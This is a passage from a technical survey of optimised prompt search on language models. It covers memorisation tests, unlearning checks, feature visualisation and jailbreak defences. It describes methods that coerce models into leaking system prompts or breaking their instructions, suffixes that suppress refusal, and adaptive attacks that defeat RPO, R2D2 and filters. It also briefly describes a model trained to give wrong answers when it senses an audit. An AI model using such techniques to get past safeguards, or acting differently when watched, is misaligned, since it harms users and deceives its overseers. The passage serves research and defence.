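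Splitting the log probability helped when the search could also change the output. AutoPrompt never found a harmless prompt with a toxic output, while ARCA found them reliably at every length tested. The researchers scored toxicity one word at a time because the optimiser exploited errors in neural classifiers that read the whole text. Word-by-word scoring is harder to exploit but quite crude. Several of the published prompts pair a celebrity's name with words that are harmless separately but together already suggest an accusation, so the toxic output is less surprising.

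ARCA's prompts are often gibberish, but adding a fluency term to φ and setting the first few words in advance made them more natural. Some prompts also transferred to the much larger GPT-3. Of 100 three-token prompts that drew toxic comments from GPT-2, about half drew the same first token from GPT-3, and a fifth drew something toxic.

Casper and colleagues asked why a developer with a working classifier wouldn't just use it as a filter. Jones and colleagues had already given a decent answer. A false alarm does little harm during an audit, but in a filter it blocks a legitimate response, possibly for some groups of users more than others. A classifier that catches only some instances of a failure can still alert developers to it during an audit, but as a filter it would let the other instances through.

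### Getting a model to output almost anything

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, used GCG with different target texts, mostly on the 7B Llama 2 chat model. They made the model output a fixed run of numbers, repeat a confidential system prompt, show the user a chosen link, and promise a refund that its instructions forbade. They could also close a conversation immediately by targeting the token that ends a response. A repetitive target raised the average response from 128 tokens to 6,019, which could increase an operator's costs. For an objective closer to an audit, they searched for strings that made a refusal as likely as possible whatever came before them. These strings were full of references to bombs, guns and other specific harms, which gives some idea of what the model's safety training covered.

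The catalogue also shows why memorisation is tricky to measure with prompt search. A 256-token prompt made the model produce that run of numbers every time, although the model had presumably never memorised it. If a long enough prompt can elicit almost any text, eliciting a text doesn't show that the model had stored it.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, deal with this by counting the length of the prompt. Let *x*\* be the shortest prompt that makes model *M* produce the text *y* exactly, with greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is

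$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^{*}|}$$

where the bars mean length in tokens. If a 10-token prompt produces a 40-token text, the ratio is 4. If the shortest prompt that works has 50 tokens, it is 0.8. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text from the training data as memorised if the ratio is above 1. Their reasoning is that a prompt shorter than the text can't simply contain it, so the model's weights must supply the rest.

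They designed the ratio partly for copyright disputes, and they object to three older definitions. Under the first, a text is memorised if the model can complete it from its opening words, but a developer can defeat that test by telling the model to refuse. Under the second, a text is memorised if any prompt elicits it, even a request to repeat it. The third compares models trained with and without the text, which takes far too much compute for large models. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) also uses compression as a measure, and notes that earlier definitions can be seen as forms of compression.

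Finding the shortest prompt for certain would mean trying every possible one. Schwarzschild and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called MiniPrompt, which runs GCG at different lengths:

1. Start with five random tokens and run GCG for up to 200 steps, using the text as the target.
2. If the model produces the text exactly, try again with one token fewer.
3. If it doesn't, try again with five more tokens and 20% more steps.
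4. Stop when the next length to try is no shorter than a prompt that has already worked, or no longer than one that has failed.

For the 40-token text, the search might fail with a five-token prompt, succeed with ten tokens and fail with nine. The next length would be 14, which is longer than the ten-token prompt already found, so the program stops and reports a ratio of 4. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the search takes between a few minutes and about ten hours per text on one graphics card.

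### Quotations, news and random strings

On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data, famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47% counted as memorised. Larger Pythia models memorised more of them. Some Wikipedia sentences from the training data also counted as memorised, but most of these were stock phrases that appear on many websites.

The researchers tested two kinds of control text, and none of it passed. The first was 100 strings of random tokens. Their failure offers little reassurance, because nearly all random strings must fail however good the search is. Each prompt has only one greedy response, and with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there are tens of thousands of times as many strings of a given length as shorter prompts.

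The second control, sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained, is much more informative because ordinary sentences are partly predictable. A good language model needs little information to reproduce a predictable sentence, and with a vocabulary of 32,000, each token of an optimised prompt can carry about 15 bits. If a 23-token sentence needed 4 bits per token, all 92 bits would in principle fit into seven prompt tokens. GCG comes nowhere near this limit, but the limit shows that a ratio of 1 is not a special threshold.

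When ChatGPT reworded the famous quotations, the average ratio fell to 0.68, which suggests that the test mostly detects exact wording. But 11% of the reworded quotations still counted as memorised, although most had probably never appeared in the training data. They may have been close to the originals or false positives.

Schwarzschild and colleagues say the threshold can be changed. They suggest setting it by how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the same text, which makes far fewer texts count as memorised. They kept to token counts because a court can understand them easily.

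### Material a model had supposedly forgotten

The ratio was most useful for checking claims that a model had forgotten something. Schwarzschild and colleagues first tested the weakest kind of unlearning, a system prompt that told a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations. The model refused a plain request, but MiniPrompt still found short prompts that produced the quotations. Across five quotations, the average ratio was above 4.7 both with and without the instruction.

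They then fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model couldn't complete any of those answers exactly, so they would have seemed forgotten under a completion test, but a considerable share still had compression ratios above 1. Finally, they tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget *Harry Potter*. Nearly as much of the *Harry Potter* text was compressible as before, and the model could still answer questions about the books in Russian.

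*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, which shares several authors with the original paper, later found that the ratio can give contradictory results. It compared Zephyr-7B with two unlearned versions on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. An attempt succeeded when a short enough optimised suffix produced the right answer. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three options, unlearning made little difference. When that letter had to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, both unlearning methods reduced success sharply. When the model had to write out the answer, one method generally reduced success and the other tended to increase it. A single number for how much a model has forgotten is therefore misleading unless the test format is reported with it.

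The ratio does have an advantage over other prompt searches here, because it limits prompt length and so leaves less room for the prompt to contain the answers, which is the risk with 100-token strings. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reduces this risk differently, by optimising one GCG suffix on some of the forgotten material and testing it on the rest, so the suffix can't just spell out the answers being tested.

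### When unseen text passes the test

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) challenges the ratio most directly. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with two sports quotations of similar length: Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missing every shot you don't take, and a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended.

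| Quotation | Length | Shortest prompt found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 tokens | 14 tokens | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 tokens | 22 tokens | 1.05 |

Gretzky's line and Brunson's remark both count as memorised under the test, although the model can't have memorised Brunson's. Cooper and colleagues conclude that passing the test isn't enough to establish memorisation, though they accept that the model may well have memorised Gretzky's line.

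This is a good but imperfect counterexample, because the researchers loosened the definition of success. They required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token (a geometric mean) instead of an exact greedy response. Over 23 tokens, that allows the whole text to have a probability as low as 9%. They made the change because of a problem with the original code, which tests whether each token of the text would be the model's top choice given the correct tokens before it, and stops at the first prompt that passes. Such prompts often pass by a tiny margin, so small numerical differences can lead the model to a different token when it generates the text itself. In 11 of 16 runs, a prompt that the code had marked as successful failed to reproduce the text. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that this affected the published results.

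They also noticed that optimised prompts often contain words from the target text. The Brunson prompt does, and so does the original paper's four-token prompt for Hamlet's most famous line, which includes the line's opening words. Jones and colleagues had ruled this out for ARCA by forbidding shared tokens. Cooper and colleagues suggest a milder correction, adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every token it reuses. A penalty of a single token would bring Brunson's ratio down to 1, so the text would no longer pass.

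Their more general solution is to compare each text with similar texts that the model can't have seen, using exactly the same search. With *N* such controls, the *p*-value for a candidate text is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

With 99 controls, a text must score higher than all of them to get a *p*-value of 0.01. The test doesn't need to ban copying or any other trick, because any trick that raises the scores of unseen texts also raises the score the text has to beat. The guarantee depends on the controls being well matched and absent from the training data, which is hard to ensure for a text such as a famous quotation.

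Schwarzschild and colleagues made this comparison informally with news articles, but they used small Pythia models. A larger model predicts unseen text better, so a fixed threshold of 1 probably becomes easier to pass as models grow. This makes the finding that larger models memorise more somewhat harder to interpret. Ratios just above 1 look like weak evidence of memorisation, but the ratios of more than 4 for quotations on Llama 2 are still fairly convincing.

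*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) uses a different compression ratio, which measures how much of a text's original context a model needs in order to continue it correctly. It involves no prompt search, and a *lower* number means stronger memorisation, so the figures aren't comparable with those from adversarial compression.

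### What a failed search shows

A successful search produces a prompt that anyone can run, but a failed one shows only that a particular optimiser found nothing within its budget. Jones and colleagues list certifying that a model *doesn't* have a failure as an unsolved problem. The compression ratio has a similar limitation. MiniPrompt finds a short prompt but can't prove that it is the shortest, so the true ratio may be higher than the reported one. In the 40-token example, the program stopped after failing with nine tokens, but another random start might have succeeded with nine, or even with six.

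Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this. They worried mainly that GCG might work better on some kinds of text than on others, which would make the differences between quotations and news articles an artefact of the optimiser. They therefore repeated the experiment with random search, which proposes tokens without using gradients, and found slightly longer prompts but the same overall pattern. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't come from the gradients. However, the model may still have memorised texts that both methods miss, since both make small changes to a random starting prompt and could get stuck in the same places.

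Cooper and colleagues' results suggest how much a search might miss. They scored Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using the 50 tokens before each passage as the prompt and a later book by the same author as the control. By their test, the model had memorised passages covering 68.5% of the book. But only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, and some passages that counted as memorised had probabilities as low as about 10<sup>−21</sup>. A model can clearly hold traces of a text that it would almost never output, though optimised prompts might recover more than these natural ones.

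This matters most when a developer uses a failed search as proof of deletion. *Obliviate* (2025) reports that its method for removing memorised text pushed the ratios for the opening sentences of *Harry Potter* below 1. The model may really have forgotten the sentences, or the training may only have made it harder for GCG to find short prompts that produce them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends treating a high ratio after unlearning as strong evidence of failure and a low one as inconclusive. Given the Brunson result, a ratio close to 1 is weaker evidence of failure than this advice implies, but a low ratio is still inconclusive.

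## Optimising prompts for a model's internal activations

ARCA and the compression ratio both target text that a model produces. A search over tokens can also target a value inside the network, such as a neuron's activation on a prompt. GCG can optimise any score that is differentiable with respect to the one-hot inputs, which includes most values inside a network. The purpose is usually different too, since people look for prompts that strongly activate a neuron to learn what it detects.

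### Hidden states and directions

A language model is a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the layer takes as input and adds its output to. In Pythia-12B, an open model, the list has 5,120 entries. Each layer also contains neurons, and a neuron's activation is the single number it outputs for a token.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study directions instead. A direction is a fixed combination of the numbers in the hidden state. If *h* is a hidden state and *v* is a vector of length 1, the dot product *h*·*v* measures how far the state lies along *v*. One example is the refusal direction in Ball and colleagues' work on transfer.

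### The precedent in image models

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the activation of one unit in an image classifier. Searching a dataset for images that already activated the unit would not have separated what causes the activation from what merely correlates with it. For instance, if photographs of boats nearly always contain water, a boat detector's top examples can't show whether it responds to the boat or the water.

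Without constraints, the optimiser produced noisy, unrecognisable patterns that activated the unit, much like adversarial examples. The usual remedy is to favour natural-looking images, but the strictest version allows only images from the dataset, which brings back the problem with boats and water. A useful method needs a constraint between these two extremes.

A single optimised image can also mislead about what a unit responds to. One unit's image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several images for the unit and optimised them to differ, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset images that activated it included a spoon with a similar texture.

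### Fluent dreaming

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted this method to text. The textual equivalent of a noisy image is gibberish, so they penalise it. For a feature *f*, which can be a neuron or a direction, and a prompt *t*, the objective is

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\lambda H(t)$$

*H* is the prompt's cross-entropy, the logarithm of its perplexity. The weight λ sets the trade-off between higher activation and a more fluent prompt.

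The best λ varies between features, so their algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), tries several at once:

1. Start with eight random 12-token prompts and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use gradients to shortlist swaps, as in GCG, and make 32 copies of each prompt with one token replaced.
3. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest $L_\lambda$, even if the same copy wins for several values.
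4. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search escape dead ends.

Two prompts that EPO found for the same neuron show how λ affects which prompt scores higher. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. A jumble of symbols and word fragments ending in "example," has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The jumble scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), but the more readable prompt scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 to 2.00). Their scores are equal at about λ = 0.6.

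The prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency form a trade-off curve, and the researcher chooses from it after the run. The researcher can learn something from every point on the curve, which makes this problem easier than the one Jain and colleagues posed for GCG, where a suffix had to be fluent enough to pass a filter and still jailbreak the model.

Letting a prompt become slightly less natural, as measured by its perplexity, can make it much more effective. In one test, Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that made "grand" the most likely next word without using that word. At a perplexity of 57, "grand" was about 40% as likely as the leading alternative. At 115, it was about 32 times as likely. Raising the perplexity to 1,481 only increased this to about 130 times. A perplexity of 115 is about one standard deviation above the average for 12-token passages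 from the Pile, the model's training data.

### What the prompts revealed

In the most detailed example, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "so if", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". It also activates strongly on combinations such as "ie for example", which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases.

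For comparison, the researchers took the 64 examples that most strongly activated the neuron from 500 million tokens of the Pile. These could have revealed the ordinary phrases, but not the odd combinations. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of normal text, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the dataset examples did.

However, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs, depending on the random starting prompts, so a single run could easily have missed what the neuron responds to. A strong activation didn't always lead to an explanation either. EPO's prompts activated a neuron in layer 3 more strongly than the dataset examples did, but they mixed list numbers, the word "depending" and words for components, with no clear theme.

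EPO compared less favourably with the dataset on random directions in the hidden states. Across 50 directions in each of seven layers, it reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens. But when the researchers kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. EPO's advantage on random directions therefore seems to come from unusual text.

Later researchers mostly target sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each direction represents one concept. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 205 such features in Gemma and Llama models. EPO's prompts activated the feature more strongly than the best dataset example for 95.1% of the features that allowed a comparison.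 However, *ContextBench* accepted any prompt with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and a cross-entropy of 9 means a perplexity of about 8,100. On Thompson and colleagues' figures for short passages, that is nearly five standard deviations above average, although the two studies used different models.

Some of the optimised prompts corrected earlier descriptions of features. One feature's top dataset examples suggested that it detected recent celebrities, but it activated more strongly on famous people from the past. Another feature, whose automatically generated description was misleading, responded mostly to the number 1.

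### Extreme prompts and ordinary use

An optimised prompt shows something a feature can respond to, which may not be what it responds to in ordinary text. Nearly every prompt that raises the "example" neuron's activation above 5 contains a phrase related to examples, but many unrelated prompts raise it to anywhere up to 5. A researcher who looked only at the strongest prompts would call it an example detector and miss its weaker responses to unrelated text.

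*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that, without strong extra assumptions about a unit, knowing its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them is not enough to reliably predict its response to other inputs. No method using only this information is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, so real features may be more predictable, but confidence in an optimised example has to come from other evidence.

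They also compared an image classifier's activations for optimised images with its activations for photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, optimised images scored close to 0 against photographs of the class they were meant to represent, and the score rose only in the last third. The network therefore processed the optimised images largely differently from the photographs, even though both activated the same final unit.

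The same researchers modified a network so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs, but an image optimised to activate that unit showed a doughnut. Altering every unit in the final layer this way reduced accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A developer could use this method to mislead an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

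The evidence from text is more encouraging. For *ADAPT*, three raters judged how clearly prompts optimised for 60 sparse-autoencoder features showed each feature's known pattern. With plain GCG, prompts that produced stronger activations tended to show the pattern more clearly (a correlation of 0.645), and adding a fluency penalty made no significant difference. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than the best dataset example were overwhelmingly clear. A prompt can evidently contain the relevant word or theme even when it is gibberish as a whole.

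This weakens the case for insisting on fluency, but the original worry remains. The raters saw each feature's top dataset examples and gave full marks only to prompts that matched them. The result therefore shows that two kinds of extreme example are consistent, but not what the feature does when it is weakly active, which was the difficulty with the "example" neuron. A sensible procedure is to form a guess from the optimised prompts and then check it on ordinary text at every level of activation.

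The choice between EPO and GCG also depends on whether the prompts need to be fluent. *ADAPT* compared the two methods on 486 features, and GCG reached higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of them, partly because it used its budget on six independent prompts. When the paper counted only prompts within its fluency range, EPO won 92.4% of the comparisons.

### From a direction to a behaviour

If a researcher already knows what an activation direction does, optimising prompts for that direction can elicit a behaviour. Graham and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, then tried to rediscover that trigger. Optimising prompts to raise the probability of wrong answers never produced one resembling the trigger. They then found a direction that separated triggering prompts from others, and prompts optimised for it made the model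 give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. However, finding the direction required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

Researchers usually exploit a known direction by adding it to the hidden states while the model runs, and call a vector used this way a steering vector. Like the refusal direction, a steering vector is typically a difference between average hidden states, for instance those for German and English prompts. Steering requires white-box access every time the model generates a response. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, tested whether a suffix could have the same effect.

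The method, ActGCG, keeps GCG's search but changes the loss. It reads activations at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's response, which are the same for every prompt. At each of four layers ℓ and each formatting position *p*, the target $t_{\ell,p}$ is the activation that the steering vector would produce. With $a_{\ell,p}$ for the activation that the suffix *s* produces, the loss is

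$$L(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\big\|a_{\ell,p}(x\oplus s)-t_{\ell,p}\big\|^2$$

Akar tried two behaviours: answering English prompts in German and not refusing harmful requests. The table gives success rates on Gemma-2-2B, with 30 prompts for German and 22 for refusal. A response counted as a success in the last column only if it satisfied HarmBench's judge.

| Method | Answers in German | Avoids refusal phrases | Carries out harmful request |
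|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added directly | 90.0% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| ActGCG suffix | 86.7% | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| GCG with a fixed target text | 36.7% | 36.4% | 13.6% |

For German, the suffix worked almost as well as the vector. For refusal, it stopped the model from using the familiar refusal phrases, but the model complied only about half as often as it did with the vector. The search came about equally close to its target activations in both cases, so a poor match doesn't seem to explain the difference. ActGCG didn't always beat ordinary GCG. On Qwen3-1.7B, it got the model to comply with 40.9% of harmful requests, compared with 50.0% for GCG.

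Akar also tried the reverse, deriving a steering vector from optimised inputs. For each of the 30 German prompts, Akar subtracted the activations without the suffix from those with it, then averaged the differences. Adding the resulting vector made Gemma answer in German 66.7% of the time at normal strength and 80% at double strength. Vectors from individual suffixes did worse, at 50% and 63.3%, perhaps because each also contained details of its own prompt.

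This shows that a usable direction can be extracted from suffixes, but not that the search can discover one. The suffixes were built to imitate a German steering vector, so recovering one from them isn't very surprising. Akar also tested the average vector on the same 30 prompts that produced it. A more informative test would extract vectors from suffixes that GCG had found using only target texts, and try them on new prompts.

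### How closely a prompt can imitate a vector

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions about how a model was trained, the probability that any prompt exactly reproduces a steered hidden state is zero. Only finitely many prompts of a given length exist, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state will almost surely land between them. Even a steering vector chosen to force a match at one token would lead to different states at the next.

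The proof doesn't establish how close a prompt can get, and Akar's German suffixes were close enough. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) helps explain why approximate imitation might work. It shows that, under certain conditions, shifting one token's hidden state has exactly the same effect on the output of an attention head (one of the units that carry information between tokens) as adding a token to the prompt. The match is exact when the state of the token receiving this information lies in a particular set, and the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from that set. The result covers a single head with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't establish the same equivalence for a whole model.

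Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a user could get the same behaviour by typing a prompt. Akar's refusal results support this caution. A safety tester who wants to know what users can do still has to look for a prompt that produces the behaviour and check the response.

### Suffix search as a probe of refusal

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, used suffix search to study where a model represents refusal. They took a known refusal direction *d* from layer 14 of a Llama 2 chat model and looked for suffixes that moved the hidden states away from it. For a chosen set *S* of layers and token positions, the main loss is

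$$L(s)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\ell,p)\in S}\left(\frac{h_{\ell,p}\cdot d}{\|d\|}\right)^2$$

Each choice of *S* tests a different hypothesis. Suppressing the direction at one location should be enough if that location controls refusal, but a wider set should work better if refusal is spread across the network. The researchers optimised one suffix for each objective over 200 steps and tested each one on new harmful requests. "Erase the direction" means removing it from the hidden states without using a suffix.

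| Objective | Avoids refusal phrases | Harmful according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| One layer, one position | 84% | 4% |
| One layer, all positions | 81% | 1% |
| All layers, one position | 76% | 0% |
| All layers, all positions | 91% | 1% |
| GCG with a fixed target text | 76% | 0% |
| Erase the direction | 98% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal is distributed across the network, because the widest objective did best at avoiding refusal phrases. They acknowledge that a wider objective might instead help by giving the search a more informative gradient. If the distribution of refusal were the reason, we might also expect widening the objective across only positions or only layers to help, but in the table both did slightly worse than targeting one location. There was only one suffix per objective, so differences of this size could be luck.

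The choice of measure matters even more. With no suffix, the model avoided the listed phrases on 39% of requests, yet HarmBench classified none of those responses as harmful. Some suffixes more than doubled the rate at which the model avoided the phrases, but they hardly changed the rate of harmful responses. The suffixes seem to have altered how the model refuses more than whether it refuses, so the comparison provides little evidence about where the model represents the decision to refuse.

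Erasing the direction did make the model comply with most requests, which is much stronger evidence that the direction matters. To learn where it matters, researchers could erase it at one set of locations at a time and score the full responses. This would test the same hypotheses without depending on how well a 200-step search optimised each objective.

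## Robust prompt optimisation: suffixes that protect, and how they fare under attack

A search that weakens a model's refusals can also strengthen them if the researcher makes a refusal the target text. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a defence this way called RPO, a 20-token suffix that a chatbot's developer places after the user's message as part of the system prompt, where users can't remove it.

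### A suffix for the worst case

Safety-trained models already refuse most plain harmful requests, so the suffix has to work after an attacker has rewritten the request. Let *x* be a harmful request, *a*(*x*) the same request after an attack *a*, and *A* the set of attacks considered. The objective has a min-max form, in which the attacker picks the most damaging attack and the defender picks the suffix *s* that best limits the damage:

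$$\min_{s}\;-\log p\big(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid a^{*}(x)\oplus s\big),\qquad a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in A}\;-\log p\big(y_{\text{comply}}\mid a(x)\oplus s\big)$$

The first expression is low when a refusal is probable. The second is the target-text loss that GCG minimises.

In a strict min-max problem, both sides compete over a single number. Here each side has its own target text, so the attack that makes the attacker's target most likely may not be the one that makes a refusal least likely. In an invented example, one attack gives the compliant opening a probability of 30% and the refusal 60%, while another gives them 10% and 5%. The rule selects the first attack because it makes the compliant opening more likely, although the second makes a refusal much less likely. Geisler and colleagues later criticised GCG for a similar mismatch between a fixed target text and what the attacker wants.

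The procedure alternates between attack and defence:

1. Start with a 20-token suffix, 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and three kinds of attack. These are GCG, a popular hand-written role-play prompt, and PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target model's replies.
2. Generate new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current suffix. For each request, keep the attack that makes the compliant opening most probable.
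3. For the next 50 steps, improve the suffix much as GCG would, testing 64 token swaps per step and keeping the one that makes refusals most probable across all the requests.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after 500 steps in total.

The suffix therefore faces only about ten rounds of new attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that the search on Llama 2 7B took about an eighth of the computation needed to find a GCG suffix. They attribute this to the model's existing tendency to refuse, but GCG also tests 512 swaps per step, exactly eight times as many as their search.

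### The original results

The main test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Each cell gives the attack success rate without and then with the suffix.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 82% → 16% | 4% → 0% | 76% → 6% | 50% → 6% |
| GCG | 58% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Hand-written prompt | 79% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

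These models are now obsolete, but the pattern of results is still useful. The PAIR results were the most impressive, because a perplexity filter already stopped nearly all the GCG attacks but did little against PAIR. The suffix also transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights the researchers couldn't see. On Vicuna, the hand-written attack prompt still worked, even though it was one of the three attacks used in the search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna had too little safety training for the suffix to build on. This doesn't explain why the suffix worked so well against PAIR on the same model.

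The results on HarmBench were much weaker. Across six attacks, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. PAIR's success rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, so new kinds of attack can't fully explain the weaker results. HarmBench also has a wider range of requests, including ones about copyrighted text, and uses a different judge. The 6% that the paper's abstract reports for GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of how the suffix would do on other requests.

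The suffix modestly reduced performance in ordinary use. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 6.57 to 5.96 for Vicuna and from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4. The models didn't start refusing harmless requests, but they sometimes mentioned the suffix in their replies, mainly when the request was short. Zhou and colleagues recommend applying the suffix only to longer messages, since stronger attacks tend to be long, but an attacker who knew this rule would have a reason to keep attacks short.

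The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee, but it is weaker than it looks because it doesn't cover how the defended model does against a new attacker, which is what a developer wants to know. Zhou and colleagues define the benefit as the defended model's score against the attacker they prepared for minus the undefended model's score against the new one. The guaranteed benefit in their formula therefore grows with the new attacker's strength, even though they write that protection may shrink if the new attacker is stronger.

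In a final test, GCG and PAIR optimised against the finished RPO suffix. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%, while both stayed at 0% on Llama 2. This was better practice than testing only old attacks, and the results made RPO look very robust.

### Training the model against GCG

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a training method that runs GCG against a model while updating its weights.

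The main obstacle is speed, since GCG took about 20 minutes to build one attack on an A100 graphics processor. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them gradually. In each round, it draws eight attacks, runs five GCG steps on each against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 rounds, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. All 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Building eight attacks from scratch in every round would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

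The model minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)-\log p(t_{\text{refuse}}\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here *x* is the attack and *t* is the compliant text that GCG is optimised to elicit. The first term pushes the model away from that text. It is 2.3 when the text has a probability of 90% and about 0.1 when the probability is 10%. The second term pushes the model towards a fixed refusal. The third term is the ordinary training loss on helpful conversations, which keeps the model useful.

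Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chatbot built from the same base model. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Zero-shot, written by a model | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| Stochastic few-shot, written by a model | 62.0% | 43.5% |
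| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a tree-search relative of PAIR | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Training against gradient search protected the R2D2 model well against that attack, but much less against the stronger attacks that a language model writes. Stochastic few-shot generation, which Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022, still worked 43.5% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include several kinds of attack. Some of the improvement came from teaching the model to refuse at all, since Zephyr complied with about two thirds of harmful requests with no attack added, and R2D2 with 14.2%.

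GCG is also a weak test of this defence, because the first term of the loss directly lowers the probability that GCG is designed to raise. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), an attack adapted to R2D2 succeeded on 100% of requests.

### Weights or tokens

RPO and R2D2 aim for the same behaviour, but RPO only chooses a 20-token suffix and leaves the model unchanged. A developer can add the suffix without access to the model's weights, try it on several models, and remove it if it causes problems. R2D2 can adjust billions of parameters, so it can teach a model to refuse in situations where no short text would make it refuse. But each new model needs its own training run, and the training can reduce general ability. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for a chat model built from an earlier or similar Mistral base.

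*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and optimises the embeddings of a few extra tokens, which don't have to match anything in the vocabulary. Unlike an outside attacker, a developer who runs the model can insert such embeddings directly. The optimised embeddings were about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, which suggests that no ordinary tokens could have the same effect. If so, restricting RPO to real tokens limits the protection it can offer, though that restriction is also why RPO works on private models.

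### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested RPO and 11 other defences with attacks they adapted to each one. Most of the defences' original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Search | 99% |
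| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised suffix | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised suffix | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Changes the weights | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Changes the weights | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Changes the weights | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | Search | 90% |
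| PromptGuard | Filters text | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Search | 90% |
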